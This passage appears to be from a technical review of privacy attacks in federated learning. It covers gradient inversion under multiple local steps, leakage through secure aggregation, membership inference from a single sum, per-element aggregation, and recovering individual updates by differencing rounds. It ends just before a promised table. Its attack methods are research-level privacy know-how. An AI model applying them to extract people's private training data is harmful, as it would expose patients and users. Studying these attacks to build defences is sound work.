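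A strong prior can also produce convincing images that were never in the client's data. *CENSOR* (2025) reports tests of several attacks over the first five rounds of training, with one image per batch. Only one attack, which relied on a generative model, still produced high-quality images, and these were similar even when the inputs were quite different. The server may therefore learn little about a patient from a sharp image of a skin lesion, beyond the diagnosis it had already inferred from the label.

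### Why several local steps blur the target

In federated averaging a client usually takes many steps before it replies. If it takes $J$ steps on batches $b_0, \dots, b_{J-1}$, passing through weights $w^{(0)}, \dots, w^{(J)}$, its update is

$$\Delta = w^{(J)} - w^{(0)} = -\eta \sum_{j=0}^{J-1} \nabla \ell(w^{(j)}; b_j)$$

The server knows the client's weights before and after local training. *NL-SME* (2025) points out that the client never sends the intermediate weights or gradients, and that the sum of its local steps need not point in the direction of any gradient at the starting weights. An attack that treats this sum as such a gradient is slightly biased, and *Deep Leakage with Generative Flow Matching Denoiser* (2026) notes that the bias grows with the number of local steps.

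A model with a single weight shows how this happens. Suppose a client holds one number, $x = 10$, and trains a weight $w$ from 0 to match it, with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(w - x)^2$ and $\eta = 0.1$. The first step moves $w$ by 1. Later steps are shorter because $w$ is closer to $x$, and after five steps $w$ has reached 4.10. A server that assumes five equal steps estimates $x$ as $4.10 / 0.5 = 8.2$. After 20 steps, the same method gives 4.4. A server that models the five steps correctly can still recover $x = 10$ by solving $x(1 - 0.9^5) = 4.10$.

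Real networks have no such simple solution, but the server can approximate the path. One approach computes the candidate images' gradient at a point on the straight line between the first and last weights, and has the search choose the point. *NL-SME* replaces the line with a curve. *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning* (Ghosh and Bhattacharya, 2026) averages the gradient over seven points on such a curve. The paper tests all three methods on a small convolutional network and 32-by-32 colour photographs.

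| Method | PSNR after 100 local steps | PSNR after 250 local steps |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the starting weights (2020) | 15.0 dB | 12.3 dB |
| One point on a straight line (2023) | 21.9 dB | 18.3 dB |
| One point on a curve (2025) | 25.8 dB | 20.3 dB |
| Seven points on a curve (2026) | 26.5 dB | 23.2 dB |

After 250 steps the newest method does better than the oldest did after 100. Long local training is therefore a weaker defence than the early attacks suggested. This experiment does favour the attacker, because the extra steps go over the same images again. In ordinary training on a larger dataset, each step brings new images. Fan and colleagues tested that case with batches of 16, and the score of their own attack fell from 18.4 dB after one step to 13.6 dB after 12. By then the update depended on 192 images. (Secure aggregation makes the server's problem harder in the same way,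 by mixing in other clients' data.)

### What repeated selection adds

Each time a client takes part again, the server gets another update to attack. An honest-but-curious server can store every update and decide later which to attack. The attack takes little compute. Fan and colleagues completed a full run of theirs in about 20 minutes on one graphics card.

The server can look for the most revealing round, which might be one early in training or one in which a client had only a few new examples. Here the sampling rate does matter, because it determines how many clients take part early. In example A, where the server draws 100 of 1,000 clients per round, 88% take part at least once in the first 20 rounds. In example B, where it draws 1,000 of a million, only 2% do. With full participation, every client would take part in those rounds.

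Suppose that the server has a 5% chance of reconstructing something useful from each participation, and that the attempts are independent. After $m$ participations its chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^m$$

This is 64% for the average client in example A, which participates 20 times, and 10% for the average client in example B, which participates twice.

The attempts are probably not independent, though, because the same client uses the same architecture, the same training settings and much of the same data each time. In Valadi and colleagues' experiments, failures persisted across repeated attempts with different random starts and settings. The attack might work every time on one client in 20 and never on the others, in which case the chance would still be 5% after 20 participations. If success instead depends mainly on which examples are in the batch, the true figure could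 be much closer to 64%. A client's tenth update may also be harder to invert than its first because of changes during training.

Joint fitting could push the chance above 64%, because updates that fail separately can succeed together. If a client computes gradients $g_1, \dots, g_m$ from the same batch in different rounds, the server can look for one set of images that explains all of them:

$$\min_x \sum_{t=1}^{m} \alpha_t \, \lVert \nabla \ell(w_t; x) - g_t \rVert^2$$

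The weights $\alpha_t$ add up to 1. The images are the same in every term but the model is different, so each round adds equations without adding unknowns. In the earlier case of 393,216 unknown pixel values and 50,000 gradient entries, ten rounds would supply 500,000 entries. Li and colleagues solve the problem by running a separate search for each round, taking each pixel's median across the results, and restarting every search from the resulting image. The median discards failed searches as long as they are fewer than half.

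| Batch size | One gradient | Several gradients from the same batch |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.4 dB | 24.9 dB |
| 8 | 13.0 dB | 22.2 dB |
| 16 | 12.9 dB | 19.4 dB |

The method also worked on text. For batches of eight news items and a network with three convolutional layers, it recovered 31% of the words from one gradient, 41% from five and 61% from ten.

Li and colleagues also tested client sampling directly, which is rare in this literature. They simulated 20 clients with 100 images each, and attacked once they had ten gradients from the same batch of eight. The score was 24.4 dB when every client took part in each round, 24.1 dB when half did and 21.8 dB when one in ten did. The likely reason for this small decline is that less frequent sampling spreads the ten gradients over more of training, and later gradients carry less information because the model has learned more, so the decline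 does not mean that $q$ affects the inversion itself.

The test also sets no limit on how long it takes to collect the ten gradients. If a client divides 100 images into 13 fixed batches and uses one each time it takes part, it must take part nearly 120 times to use one batch ten times. At $q = 0.1$ that takes about 1,200 rounds. In example A, which has 200 rounds, the average client would use any one batch at most twice. A client that reshuffles its images will almost never repeat a batch of eight, because 186 billion such batches are possible. Joint fitting is more realistic when a client computes its gradient on all its data each time, as a small clinic might. If the clinic takes part 20 times, the server gets 20 gradients from the same patients. In example B, though, hardly any client takes part even ten times.

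Fewer gradients may be enough in some systems. *Twice the Gradient, Twice the Privacy Risk in Federated Learning?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on recommender systems that keep part of the model on the user's device, so a single gradient fits too many possible reconstructions. Using gradients from several training steps reduced the error, even when the steps were up to 230 apart, though the attack weakened as the model converged. If each step is a round, 230 steps is far longer than the average gap of ten rounds between a client's participations in example A. In example B the average gap is 1,000 rounds, but after about one participation in five, the client would still participate again within 230 rounds.

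### Two conflicting accounts of the risk

Researchers disagree about how often inversion would succeed in practice, and the answer can affect real projects. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model together to predict readmission after heart failure. The national privacy regulator concluded that the model weights might expose patient data through inversion, and the project was not extended.

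Several researchers have concluded that the danger of reconstruction is overstated. In 2024, Zhu and colleagues tested nine attacks in simulated federated training. Many reconstructed good images from a single gradient, but most failed when clients trained on several batches before sending an update. The most successful attack required two extra layers in the model, which an honest-but-curious server would not insert.

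Valadi and colleagues gave the server better conditions, but its attacks still mostly failed. They used one image per batch, one local step and known labels, and attacked five modern networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They chose the easiest of five candidate images to reconstruct and made 30 attempts on each network. Three object-detection models also resisted reconstruction under normal training. The researchers conclude that reconstruction without a learned prior is improbable for modern image models in their standard configurations.

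Fan and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion with an attack called FedLeak. They reviewed published applications and software libraries to find realistic settings for eight factors, including batch size, model, stage of training and local steps, and they call the result a practical evaluation protocol. Its basic model is ResNet10, a ten-layer convolutional network that starts from pretrained weights, and its batch sizes range from 16 to 64. FedLeak infers the labels and uses no learned prior. They changed the search to match only the largest half of the gradient entries and to damp steps that would overshoot.

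The table gives results from both papers. "Standard search" is the attack by Valadi and colleagues, which matches the whole gradient and also uses normalisation statistics estimated from other images. For FedLeak, the verdicts for the first four settings follow Fan and colleagues' scale for interpreting PSNR.

| Attack | Model | Images | Batch size | Local steps | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
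| Standard search | Swin-T | ImageNet | 1 | 1 | SSIM 0.39 | Coarse shapes and colours |
| Standard search | Swin-T | ImageNet | 2 | 1 | SSIM 0.11 | Almost entirely noise |
| Standard search | SwinV2-T | ImageNet | 1 | 1 | SSIM 0.34 | Traces of colour |
| Standard search | ConvNeXt-T | ImageNet | 1 | 1 | SSIM 0.34 | Traces of colour |
| Standard search | MaxViT-T | ImageNet | 1 | 1 | SSIM 0.21 | Almost entirely noise |
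| Standard search | ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 1 | 1 | SSIM 0.02 | Almost entirely noise |
| FedLeak | ResNet10 | Small photographs | 16 | 1 | 23.1 dB | Nearly all recognisable |
| FedLeak | ResNet10 | ImageNet | 64 | 1 | 19.0 dB | Most recognisable |
| FedLeak | ResNet10 | Lung and colon tissue | 16 | 1 | 18.4 dB | Most recognisable |
| FedLeak | ViT | Lung and colon tissue | 32 | 1 | 15.6 dB | Most recognisable |
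| FedLeak | ResNet10 | Lung and colon tissue | 16 | 12 | 13.6 dB, SSIM 0.68 | 20.4% recognisable to volunteers |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. ResNet10 is a small, older design, and Valadi and colleagues also found an older convolutional network vulnerable. Fan and colleagues defend their choice with a review of 47 medical applications. Of these, 35 used convolutional networks and four used transformers, the newer family that includes ViT and Swin.

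The papers also use different measures of success. A poor reconstruction can score well on PSNR. A flat patch in an image's exact average colour scores about 14 dB if the image's pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.2, and tissue slides are often fairly uniform in colour. Fan and colleagues compare each original with the reconstruction most like it, which can also raise scores. Their human test is more informative. Three volunteers judged whether an original and its reconstruction showed the same thing, and agreed that they did for 20.4% of images in the setting with 12 local steps. If that rate applies evenly, a server could recognise about 39 of the 192 images behind one update. Valadi and colleagues also relied partly on visual inspection, because matching colours can raise SSIM too, but they used only one target image per setting.

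Neither explanation accounts for the results on vision transformers. FedLeak scored 15.6 dB on one with 32 images per batch, while Valadi and colleagues recovered only noise from another with a single image. The datasets and exact models differ, so these results don't directly contradict each other, but they lead to a deeper disagreement about why attacks fail.

Fan and colleagues argue that earlier attacks failed because their search stopped well short of the solution. In their view, a network with far more parameters than pixels almost always has only one solution, the true images. They show that an older attack ended with a gradient distance of 0.15 to 0.2, while adding visible noise to the true image changed the gradient by less than 0.1. The older attack had therefore not found a matching image. Matching half of the gradient entries rather than all of them raised FedLeak's score from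 15.1 to 21.3 dB on small photographs.

Valadi and colleagues argue that the gradient often lacks usable information. They moved in small steps from random noise towards the true image and checked whether each step reduced the gradient distance more than ten random steps of the same size. On small photographs, a random step reduced the distance more than the step towards the true image 76% of the time for MaxViT-T, so a search starting from noise would have little to guide it. For ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T, the step towards the true image reduced the distance more at least 90% of the time, but the attack still failed. Starting the search from a partly corrupted copy of the true image gave a result only about as good as that copy. They take this to suggest that many different images fit the gradient almost equally well.

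A better search might change the result for those two networks. Valadi and colleagues did not try matching only the largest gradient entries, and Fan and colleagues did not test ConvNeXt-T. Running FedLeak on both networks with one image per batch would show whether the search or the gradient limits reconstruction.

For a hospital consortium, the more cautious reading is safer for now. Valadi and colleagues say that common medical set-ups, with small convolutional networks and low-resolution images, resemble the ones they found vulnerable, and that their conclusions do not cover these set-ups. They tested only images, so their results also do not settle the question for keyboard models or tables of patient records.

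## What the sum of a cohort hides

Secure aggregation gives the server only the cohort's sum and the list of contributors, so it has no individual updates to invert. In *Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning using Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption* (Hosseini, Chen and Khisti, 2025), clients encrypt their gradients with a jointly created key, so the server can decrypt only the total, and only with help from enough of the clients. The server receives the same information as it would under protocols that use pairwise masks.

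To isolate one client's update, the server would have to subtract the other clients' updates, which it does not have. In a cohort of size $K$, the other $K - 1$ updates therefore act as noise. Once a client is in the cohort, the sampling rate does not affect how well its update is hidden. A cohort of 100 hides each member's update equally well whether the server drew the cohort from 200 clients or from two million.

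### A Gaussian toy model

Suppose that every update has $d$ entries, each an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$, and that clients' updates are independent of one another. The server knows the distribution but not the draws. Let $X$ be one client's update and $S$ the sum. In each dimension, $S$ has variance $K\sigma^2$. For somebody who already knew $X$, only the other $K-1$ updates would be uncertain, with variance $(K-1)\sigma^2$. The mutual information is half the logarithm of the ratio of these variances, added up over the dimensions:

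$$I(X;S) = \frac{d}{2} \ln \frac{K\sigma^2}{(K-1)\sigma^2} = \frac{d}{2} \ln\left(1 + \frac{1}{K-1}\right)$$

The natural logarithm gives the answer in nats, each worth 1.44 bits. The sum reveals 0.347 nats per dimension at $K = 2$ and 0.005 at $K = 100$. Over a million dimensions, 0.005 nats still adds up to about 5,000 nats, or 7,250 bits. (Here $d$ counts the effective dimensions, the independent directions in which updates vary. It can be far smaller than the number of parameters.)

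These figures apply to a client in the cohort. Multiplying them by the chance of selection, $K/N$, gives the expected leakage per round, which the table shows for 1,000 clients and a million effective dimensions.

| Cohort size $K$ | Chance of selection | Nats revealed if selected | Expected nats per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 346,574 | 693 |
| 10 | 1% | 52,680 | 527 |
| 100 | 10% | 5,025 | 503 |
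| 1,000 | 100% | 500 | 500 |

The expected leakage is close to $d/(2N)$ for any cohort of more than a few clients, because a smaller cohort includes each client less often but reveals more about those it includes, and the two effects nearly cancel. At $K = 1$ the formula gives infinite leakage, because the sum is the client's own update.

### Reconstruction and recognition

Five thousand nats spread over a million dimensions help little with reconstruction. The server's best estimate of each entry of $X$ is the cohort average, $S/K$, which removes only 1% of the uncertainty when $K = 100$. Gradient inversion therefore produces worse images as more clients are added to the sum.

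Recognition is much easier. Suppose the server has two candidate updates and knows that the client sent one of them. It can subtract each candidate from the sum and check which remainder looks more like the sum of $K-1$ ordinary updates. Every dimension adds a little evidence. If the candidates are two random draws from the toy model, the server picks the wrong one with probability of about

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{2d}{K-1}}\right)$$

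where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. A guess without any evidence would be wrong 50% of the time.

| Effective dimensions | $K = 10$ | $K = 100$ | $K = 1{,}000$ | $K = 10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 210 | 0.03% | 15% | 37% | 46% |
| 7,850 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 2.4% | 27% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 0 | practically 0 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

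For a model with a million effective dimensions, neither example A's cohort of 100 nor example B's cohort of 1,000 would prevent recognition.

### Where real updates depart from the model

Real updates differ in size. Federated averaging multiplies each update by the client's number of examples, so a large hospital's update can dominate the sum. If one client's weighted update is ten times as long as any other client's, its variance is 100 times as large, and the sum reveals $\frac{d}{2}\ln(1 + \frac{100}{K-1})$ nats about it. At $K = 100$ this is 0.349 nats per dimension, so the large hospital is about as exposed as an ordinary client in a cohort of two.

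Updates may also depend on one another. In the extreme case, all clients hold the same data and take the same steps, and a server that knows this can divide the sum by $K$ to get each client's update exactly. The server may also know something about the other clients' data, in which case their updates add less noise around the one it is trying to infer.

Finally, the entries of an update are not normally distributed. In many models, most entries are close to zero for most clients, and a few clients have large values where the others have values near zero. The toy model badly understates how much the sum reveals about those entries.

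### Bounds and measurements on average leakage

Elkordy and colleagues proved a bound that does not require updates to be exactly Gaussian. Each client computes one gradient on a batch of $B$ examples, and the information that the sum reveals about one client's update satisfies

$$I \le \frac{d^*}{2} \ln\frac{K}{K-1} + \frac{C d^*}{(K-1)B}$$

The first term is the toy model's formula, where the number of effective dimensions is $d^*$, the rank of the gradients' covariance matrix. The second term accounts for gradients that are not quite Gaussian. It shrinks as batches grow, because an average over more examples is closer to Gaussian. The constant $C$ depends on the gradients' distribution and is generally unknown, so the bound shows how leakage falls with $K$ but does not give a figure for a particular system.

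The proof assumes that all clients draw their data from the same distribution. One version also assumes that a gradient's entries become independent after a suitable rescaling. Elkordy and colleagues acknowledge that the theory supporting this second assumption requires a smooth loss function, which excludes many ordinary deep networks.

In this bound, $K$ is the number of clients whose updates reach the sum and who do not share them with the server. If 90 clients in a cohort of 100 collude with the server, the server can subtract their updates from the sum, and each of the remaining ten updates is then hidden only by the other nine.

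To cover a whole run, Elkordy and colleagues multiply the per-round bound by the number of rounds the client took part in, which averages $TK/N$ under uniform sampling. In the toy model with a million dimensions, the average client would reveal about 100,000 nats over 20 participations in example A and about 1,000 nats over two in example B. Multiplying in this way assumes that the other clients' updates are fresh noise in every round.

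They also measured leakage in simulations with cohorts of 2 to 50 clients and models of up to about 90,000 parameters. They trained a small neural network to estimate the mutual information between a client's update and the sum, and divided the result by the estimated information content of the training images.

| Images | Local training | Leakage per round with more than 20 clients | Roughly equivalent to |
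|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | One gradient on 32 images | Under 2% of the batch | 0.6 images |
| Small colour photographs | One gradient on 32 images | Under 5% of the batch | 1.6 images |
| Handwritten digits | One pass over 1,200 images | Under 0.1% of the dataset | 1.2 images |
| Small colour photographs | One pass over 1,000 images | Under 0.1% of the dataset | 1 image |

The last column, which multiplies each percentage by the number of images, shows that the very low percentages for full local training come mostly from a larger denominator. The same applies to batch size. With 20 clients, leakage on photographs fell from about 12% of a batch of 16 to under 1% of a batch of 256. Those percentages correspond to about 1.9 images and fewer than 2.6 images, so the total may not have fallen.

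Leakage rose when clients made more passes over their data, probably because their updates became more specific to that data. More local steps can therefore make an update stand out in the sum, even though they make each image harder to reconstruct.

Leakage fell as cohorts grew in every setting, including a test on handwriting from 3,500 people in which Elkordy and colleagues kept one target client in every round and drew the rest of the cohort at random. But with a linear model and almost no added noise, they measured 0.234% leakage for two clients and 0.046% for 1,000, a fivefold fall, while the toy model predicts a fall of nearly 700-fold. The estimator may be unable to resolve such small amounts, so its readings for large cohorts are weak evidence.

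### Membership inference from one sum

An image's worth of information is far too little to rebuild a dataset, but it is more than enough to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a particular record or dataset was used in training. Answering that question is called membership inference. According to *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023), earlier membership attacks needed each client's own update and so failed against secure aggregation.

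Ngo, Östman and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*, showed that the sum from a single round can be enough. They simulated 100 clients, of which 60, 70 or 90 took part, and attacked only the first round. One model had 210 parameters and sorted census records into two classes. The other had 7,850 and recognised handwritten digits. The server has to decide which of two possible updates a client sent:

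1. It simulates local training 25,000 times to learn the mean and covariance of a typical update, and multiplies both by $K-1$ to describe the sum of the other clients' updates.
2. It searches thousands of simulated updates for the two that are easiest to tell apart.
3. It receives a sum that contains one of the two, subtracts each in turn, and chooses the one that leaves the more probable remainder.

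Over 5,000 trials for each starting model, the server could keep both error rates (mistaking the first update for the second, and the reverse) down to 0.5% on the census data and even lower on the digits. Raising the cohort size from 60 to 90 made little difference.

Ngo and colleagues also expressed the result in terms of differential privacy, treating the sum as the output and the client's update as the secret. Even at $\varepsilon = 7$, which allows one update to make an outcome about 1,100 times as likely as another would, $\delta$ would have to exceed 0.1, whereas a meaningful guarantee requires a tiny $\delta$. The true privacy loss may be even higher, because 5,000 trials cannot demonstrate an $\varepsilon$ much above 7.

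Their explanation is the ratio of dimensions to clients. If no update is longer than a fixed multiple of $\sqrt{d}$, the two most different updates lie at least

$$\Delta = 2\sqrt{\frac{d}{K-1}}$$

apart, measured in standard deviations of the noise. To keep both error rates at 31% or more, $\Delta$ must not exceed 1, which takes at least four other clients for every parameter. That means 840 for the census model, 31,400 for the digit model and four million for a model with a million parameters. Practical cohorts are nowhere near that last figure.

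The result disproves the idea that secure aggregation alone guarantees privacy. It is less informative about practical attacks, because the test favours the server in two ways. First, the server picks the most distinguishable pair of updates it can find, whereas for two typical updates with 210 dimensions and a cohort of 90, its error rate in the toy model is 14%. Second, the server has both candidate updates in full, and a real server would need nearly all the information in a hospital's records to compute them. A real server is more likely to have one patient's record and to be used to test whether the hospital trained on it, in which case the hospital's other records add further noise.

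The test is conservative in other respects. Ngo and colleagues point out that later rounds would give the server more observations, and that independent updates, which they assumed, are the best case for privacy.

The disagreement with Elkordy and colleagues is therefore mostly about what to measure. Even when the average leakage is a small share of a whole dataset, the server can be nearly certain about one fact in it. For a patient whose presence in a clinic's dataset would reveal a diagnosis, the server's certainty about that fact matters more than the average leakage.

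After training, an aggregate can still reveal who contributed. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) describes institutions that jointly publish a low-dimensional summary of their donors' cells. Donors who contributed tend to fit the summary more closely than others do, so an attacker with someone's measurements can use the fit to test whether that person contributed. Secure aggregation hides each institution's message but does not limit what the published summary reveals.

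Ngo and colleagues note that splitting a large model into small pieces and summing each piece separately does not solve the problem, because the server receives all the pieces and the losses add up. In *ERIS*, Fenoglio, Polverino and colleagues (2026) avoid this by sending each piece to a different aggregator, with some clients acting as aggregators. They prove that the fraction of the update an aggregator sees limits the leakage to it, and they keep the assignment fixed so that no aggregator collects the whole vector over time. But each aggregator receives its piece from each client separately, so other clients' updates no longer hide an individual client's, and aggregators that collude can combine their pieces.

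### When a sum could give a guarantee

*Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition* (Zhang, Psounis and Avestimehr, 2024) examines whether other clients' updates can ever provide differential privacy without added noise. It considers record-level privacy when a client replaces one record with another.

For the sum alone to provide differential privacy with a small $\delta$, a new record's gradient must be a weighted combination of gradients that the cohort could already have produced. If it points in a new direction, the sum can take a value that was impossible before, and a server that sees this value can tell that the data changed. No finite $\varepsilon$ can account for such a value, so $\delta$ would have to be at least the probability that the record enters the batch. For a batch of 32 from 1,200 records, that probability is 2.7%, far above the $\delta = 10^{-10}$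 used for the Gboard models.

Large networks usually don't meet this condition because they have more parameters than the cohort has records. A hundred clients with 1,000 records each supply at most 100,000 linearly independent gradients, too few to span the million-dimensional gradient space of a model with a million parameters.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the sum can be differentially private under a special way of sampling records, in which each client multiplies its examples' gradients by Gaussian random weights. This holds if every client's gradients vary in every direction, and the bound on $\varepsilon$ falls as the cohort grows. It also holds if all gradients stay within the same smaller space and vary in every direction there. Training may come close to meeting this second condition, since gradients in large networks tend to concentrate in a few directions, but checking would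 require access to individual gradients, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clients still need to add noise, though perhaps only in the directions where the other updates supply too little noise.

### Rare words and other sparse coordinates

The condition can fail in a keyboard model, which stores a row of numbers for each word in an embedding table. If only one cohort member typed a word, that word's row in the sum is that client's own contribution, with no noise from the others.

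A client who used a word is more likely to be the only one in its cohort who did if the cohort is small and the word is rare. If a fraction $p$ of clients use the word, independently of one another, this probability is $(1-p)^{K-1}$ in a cohort of $K$ clients.

| Clients who use the word | $K = 100$ | $K = 1{,}000$ | $K = 10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% | 37% | 0.005% |
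| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

When the sum for a cohort of 1,000 reveals a rare surname or the name of a drug, the server learns that at least one of the 1,000 people typed that word. The sum doesn't include names, so the server doesn't automatically learn who typed it, though sometimes the word itself identifies the person.

Linear layers can leak in the same way. If each client takes a single step and only one example in the whole cohort activates a certain output, the server can recover that example's input exactly, however many other clients contributed.

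Elkordy and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which three clients have zeros in the last quarter of their updates and a fourth does not. They consider it unlikely during training, because clients with similar data should have nonzero entries in the same places. This assumption is reasonable for their image experiments but not for vocabularies, because most people use some words that few others do.

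### Per-element secure aggregation

One response is to reveal an entry of the sum only when enough clients contributed to it. Suimon, Koizumi and colleagues (2025), in *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning*, set a threshold $t$ and add a second layer of masks to an existing protocol. A small group of users, the decryptors, share these masks with the clients:

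1. Each client adds the extra masks to its update, but only where the update is not zero, and sends the server a list of those positions.
2. The server forwards the lists to the decryptors, who count the contributors at each position.
3. Where the count reaches $t$, the decryptors return the masks, and the server can remove them from the sum. All other positions stay hidden.

A server gains nothing by falsifying the lists. Suppose that $t = 3$, arithmetic is modulo 100, and only client 1 contributed at some position, with a value of 7 and an extra mask of 45, so the sum there is 52. If the server claims that clients 2 and 3 also contributed, the decryptors return the total of all three clients' masks, say $45 + 20 + 61$, which is 26 modulo 100. Subtracting that total from 52 gives 26 instead of 7.

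The main drawback is added communication. In the underlying protocol, decryptors help the server rebuild masks from short seeds. Here they have to send the mask values themselves, because a seed would reveal the mask values at every position. To limit the added communication, Suimon and colleagues protect only selected fully connected layers, which make up 5% to 40% of the update depending on the model. They report acceptable overhead and a minimal effect on the model's performance.

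Suppose a model has a million parameters, the scheme protects 40% of them, and 5% of those are nonzero in a given update. At four bytes per position, each client's list takes roughly 80 kB. Unless the server compresses the lists further, it would forward roughly 8 MB to every decryptor in example A and 80 MB in example B.

The lists also weaken privacy, because they reveal to the server and the decryptors which positions each client changed. Suimon and colleagues accept this and consider it a small threat. For an embedding table it would be a serious one, since the positions show which words each person typed. Ordinary secure aggregation can leak the words a cohort typed, but it hides which client typed them. Applying the scheme to a keyboard's vocabulary would link those words to individual clients.

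The threshold also affects what the model can learn. With $t = 10$ and a cohort of 1,000, a word that one client in 1,000 uses would almost never reach the threshold, so its row would almost never change. With a cohort of 10,000, the word would reach the threshold in about half of all rounds.

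## Recovering individual updates by comparing rounds

Secure aggregation protects each round separately. The server still receives a new sum every round, and client sampling means each sum covers a different group of clients. If clients' updates stay roughly the same from round to round, the server can combine the sums to isolate one client's update.

Suppose that three clients each send a single number that never changes, and the server draws two of them per round.

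| Round | Cohort | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clients 1 and 2 | 5 |
| 2 | Clients 2 and 3 | 8 |
| 3 | Clients 1 and 3 | 11 |

Adding the sums of rounds 1 and 3 counts client 1 twice and the others once each. Subtracting the sum of round 2 removes the others:

$$x_1 = \frac{5 + 11 - 8}{2} = 4$$

The same method gives 1 for client 2 and 7 for client 3, although the secure aggregation protocol worked correctly in all three rounds.

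With full participation, the server would have received 12 three times and could not have separated the clients, so sampling makes inference easier here. Dropouts can have the same effect. In an example from So and colleagues, clients 1, 2 and 3 take part in one round and only clients 1 and 2 in the next, so subtracting the sums leaves client 3's contribution. A consortium of 20 hospitals that never samples is exposed in the same way whenever one hospital misses a round.

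### A system of linear equations

Let $P$ be the participation matrix, with a row for each round and a column for each client. Let $X$ be a table with one client's update in each row, and $S$ a table with one round's sum in each row. If updates never change, then

$$S = PX, \qquad \text{in the example} \quad \begin{pmatrix} 5 \\ 8 \\ 11 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 4 \\ 1 \\ 7 \end{pmatrix}$$

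The server has $S$ and $P$ and must solve for $X$. It can solve for all clients at once if $P$ has rank $N$, meaning no client's column is a linear combination of other clients' columns. This takes at least $N$ rounds. Each model parameter gives its own system of equations, but $P$ is the same in all of them, so a large model adds little difficulty.

Real updates do change, so the equations hold only approximately. The server can then choose the $X$ that fits the sums best, by least squares:

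$$\hat{X} = (P^\top P)^{-1} P^\top S$$

This estimates each client's average update over the rounds. Suppose that a client's update varies around its average with variance $\tau^2$ in each entry, independently from round to round. For random cohorts and $T$ well above $N$, the error in each entry of $\hat{X}$ has a variance of about

$$\frac{N \tau^2}{(T-N)(1-q)}$$

With 50 clients, $q = 0.2$ and 100 rounds, the variance of the estimate is $1.25\tau^2$, so it is slightly noisier than a single update. After 300 rounds, the variance is $0.25\tau^2$.

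The cohort size matters only through the factor $1-q$. A larger cohort makes each sum noisier but includes each client more often, and these effects nearly cancel, as they do for the expected leakage from a single round. A server that samples 1% of clients therefore needs about as many rounds as one that samples 10%. The cohorts become too similar for the attack to work only when $q$ approaches 1.

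### When random cohorts provide enough equations

So and colleagues proved that random selection almost always gives $P$ full rank after $N$ rounds. Their theorem covers two ways of drawing the cohort. For draws of a fixed size, $K$ and $N-K$ must both be at least a constant fraction of $N$, and the probability of failure then shrinks exponentially as $N$ grows. For independent selection with a fixed probability $q$ below one half, the probability of full rank is at least about

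$$1 - 2N(1-q)^N - N(N-1)\left(q^2 + (1-q)^2\right)^N$$

The subtracted terms correspond to simple accidents. A client may never take part, which leaves a column of zeros, or a round may have no participants, which leaves a row of zeros. Two clients may also take part in exactly the same rounds, or two rounds may have the same participants. For 40 clients and $q = 0.2$, the formula gives about 99%. For 1,000 clients and $q = 0.1$, failure is practically impossible.

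The theorem assumes that clients' models never change. To test the attack on a real model, So and colleagues trained an image classifier on handwritten digits with 40 clients, sampling eight per round. The model had largely converged by round 260, and they applied least squares to the next 40 rounds. They interpret the mean reconstruction error of 0.00172 as successful recovery of every local model.

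That number does not show that the attack recovers individual updates, which would require an error that is small compared with the updates themselves. It is the squared length of the error divided by the squared length of the client's whole model, so the error is about 4% as long as the model. But the server already has the global model, and each client's model differs from it only by a small update. If the update is also 4% as long as the model, a server that ignores the sums and guesses that every client's model equals the global one gets the same score. If the update is only 1% as long, that guess has an error of 0.0001, about one-seventeenth of the attack's. With 40 rounds for 40 clients, the server also has no spare equations for averaging out changes.

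In a 2023 revision, So and colleagues offer more direct evidence. They applied gradient inversion to the models they had recovered and obtained images similar in quality to the originals. They compared the images qualitatively, but the global model alone could not have produced them. They also report extensive leakage even when models change between rounds, and they credit Pejó and Biczók with pointing out in 2020 the problem of comparing rounds.

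### Finding a hidden participation matrix

The server normally knows $P$. Lam, Wei and colleagues (2021) showed in *Gradient Disaggregation* that a server without $P$ can sometimes work it out from the sums if it also knows how many times each client took part in each block of ten rounds. They note that Google's 2019 system collects similar figures to make sure training does not drain phones' batteries.

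Since $S = PX$, every column of $S$ is a linear combination of the clients' attendance records. If there are enough parameters and the clients' updates are different enough, every attendance record is also a linear combination of the columns of $S$. The server can therefore search for patterns of zeros and ones that are linear combinations of these columns and agree with the counts.

Suppose the example has a fourth round, again with clients 1 and 2, and each client's update has many entries. The sums in rounds 1 and 4 are identical, so an attendance record can be a combination of the columns of $S$ only if it has the same entry in both rounds. This leaves eight of the 16 possible patterns. Client 1 took part once in the first two rounds and twice in the last two, and only the pattern 1, 0, 1, 1 fits those counts. Client 3 took part once in each half, which fits both 0, 1, 1, 0 and 1, 0,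 0, 1, so the server needs more rounds or counts over shorter periods to tell which is correct.

With only the original three rounds, all eight possible patterns would have been combinations of the columns of $S$, so the sums could not have ruled any out. The search therefore needs more rounds than clients. In simulations with 256 clients and a 10% sampling rate, Lam and colleagues recovered the entire matrix from 512 rounds but nothing from 256.

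The method uses an integer-programming solver to search for each client's record separately, and the solver can confirm that only one record fits. When updates vary, the method first reduces $S$ to its $N$ strongest components, then looks for the record that comes closest to fitting. After recovering $P$, it uses least squares to find the updates.

The next table gives the share of the matrix they recovered at three sampling rates, using simulated updates that never change.

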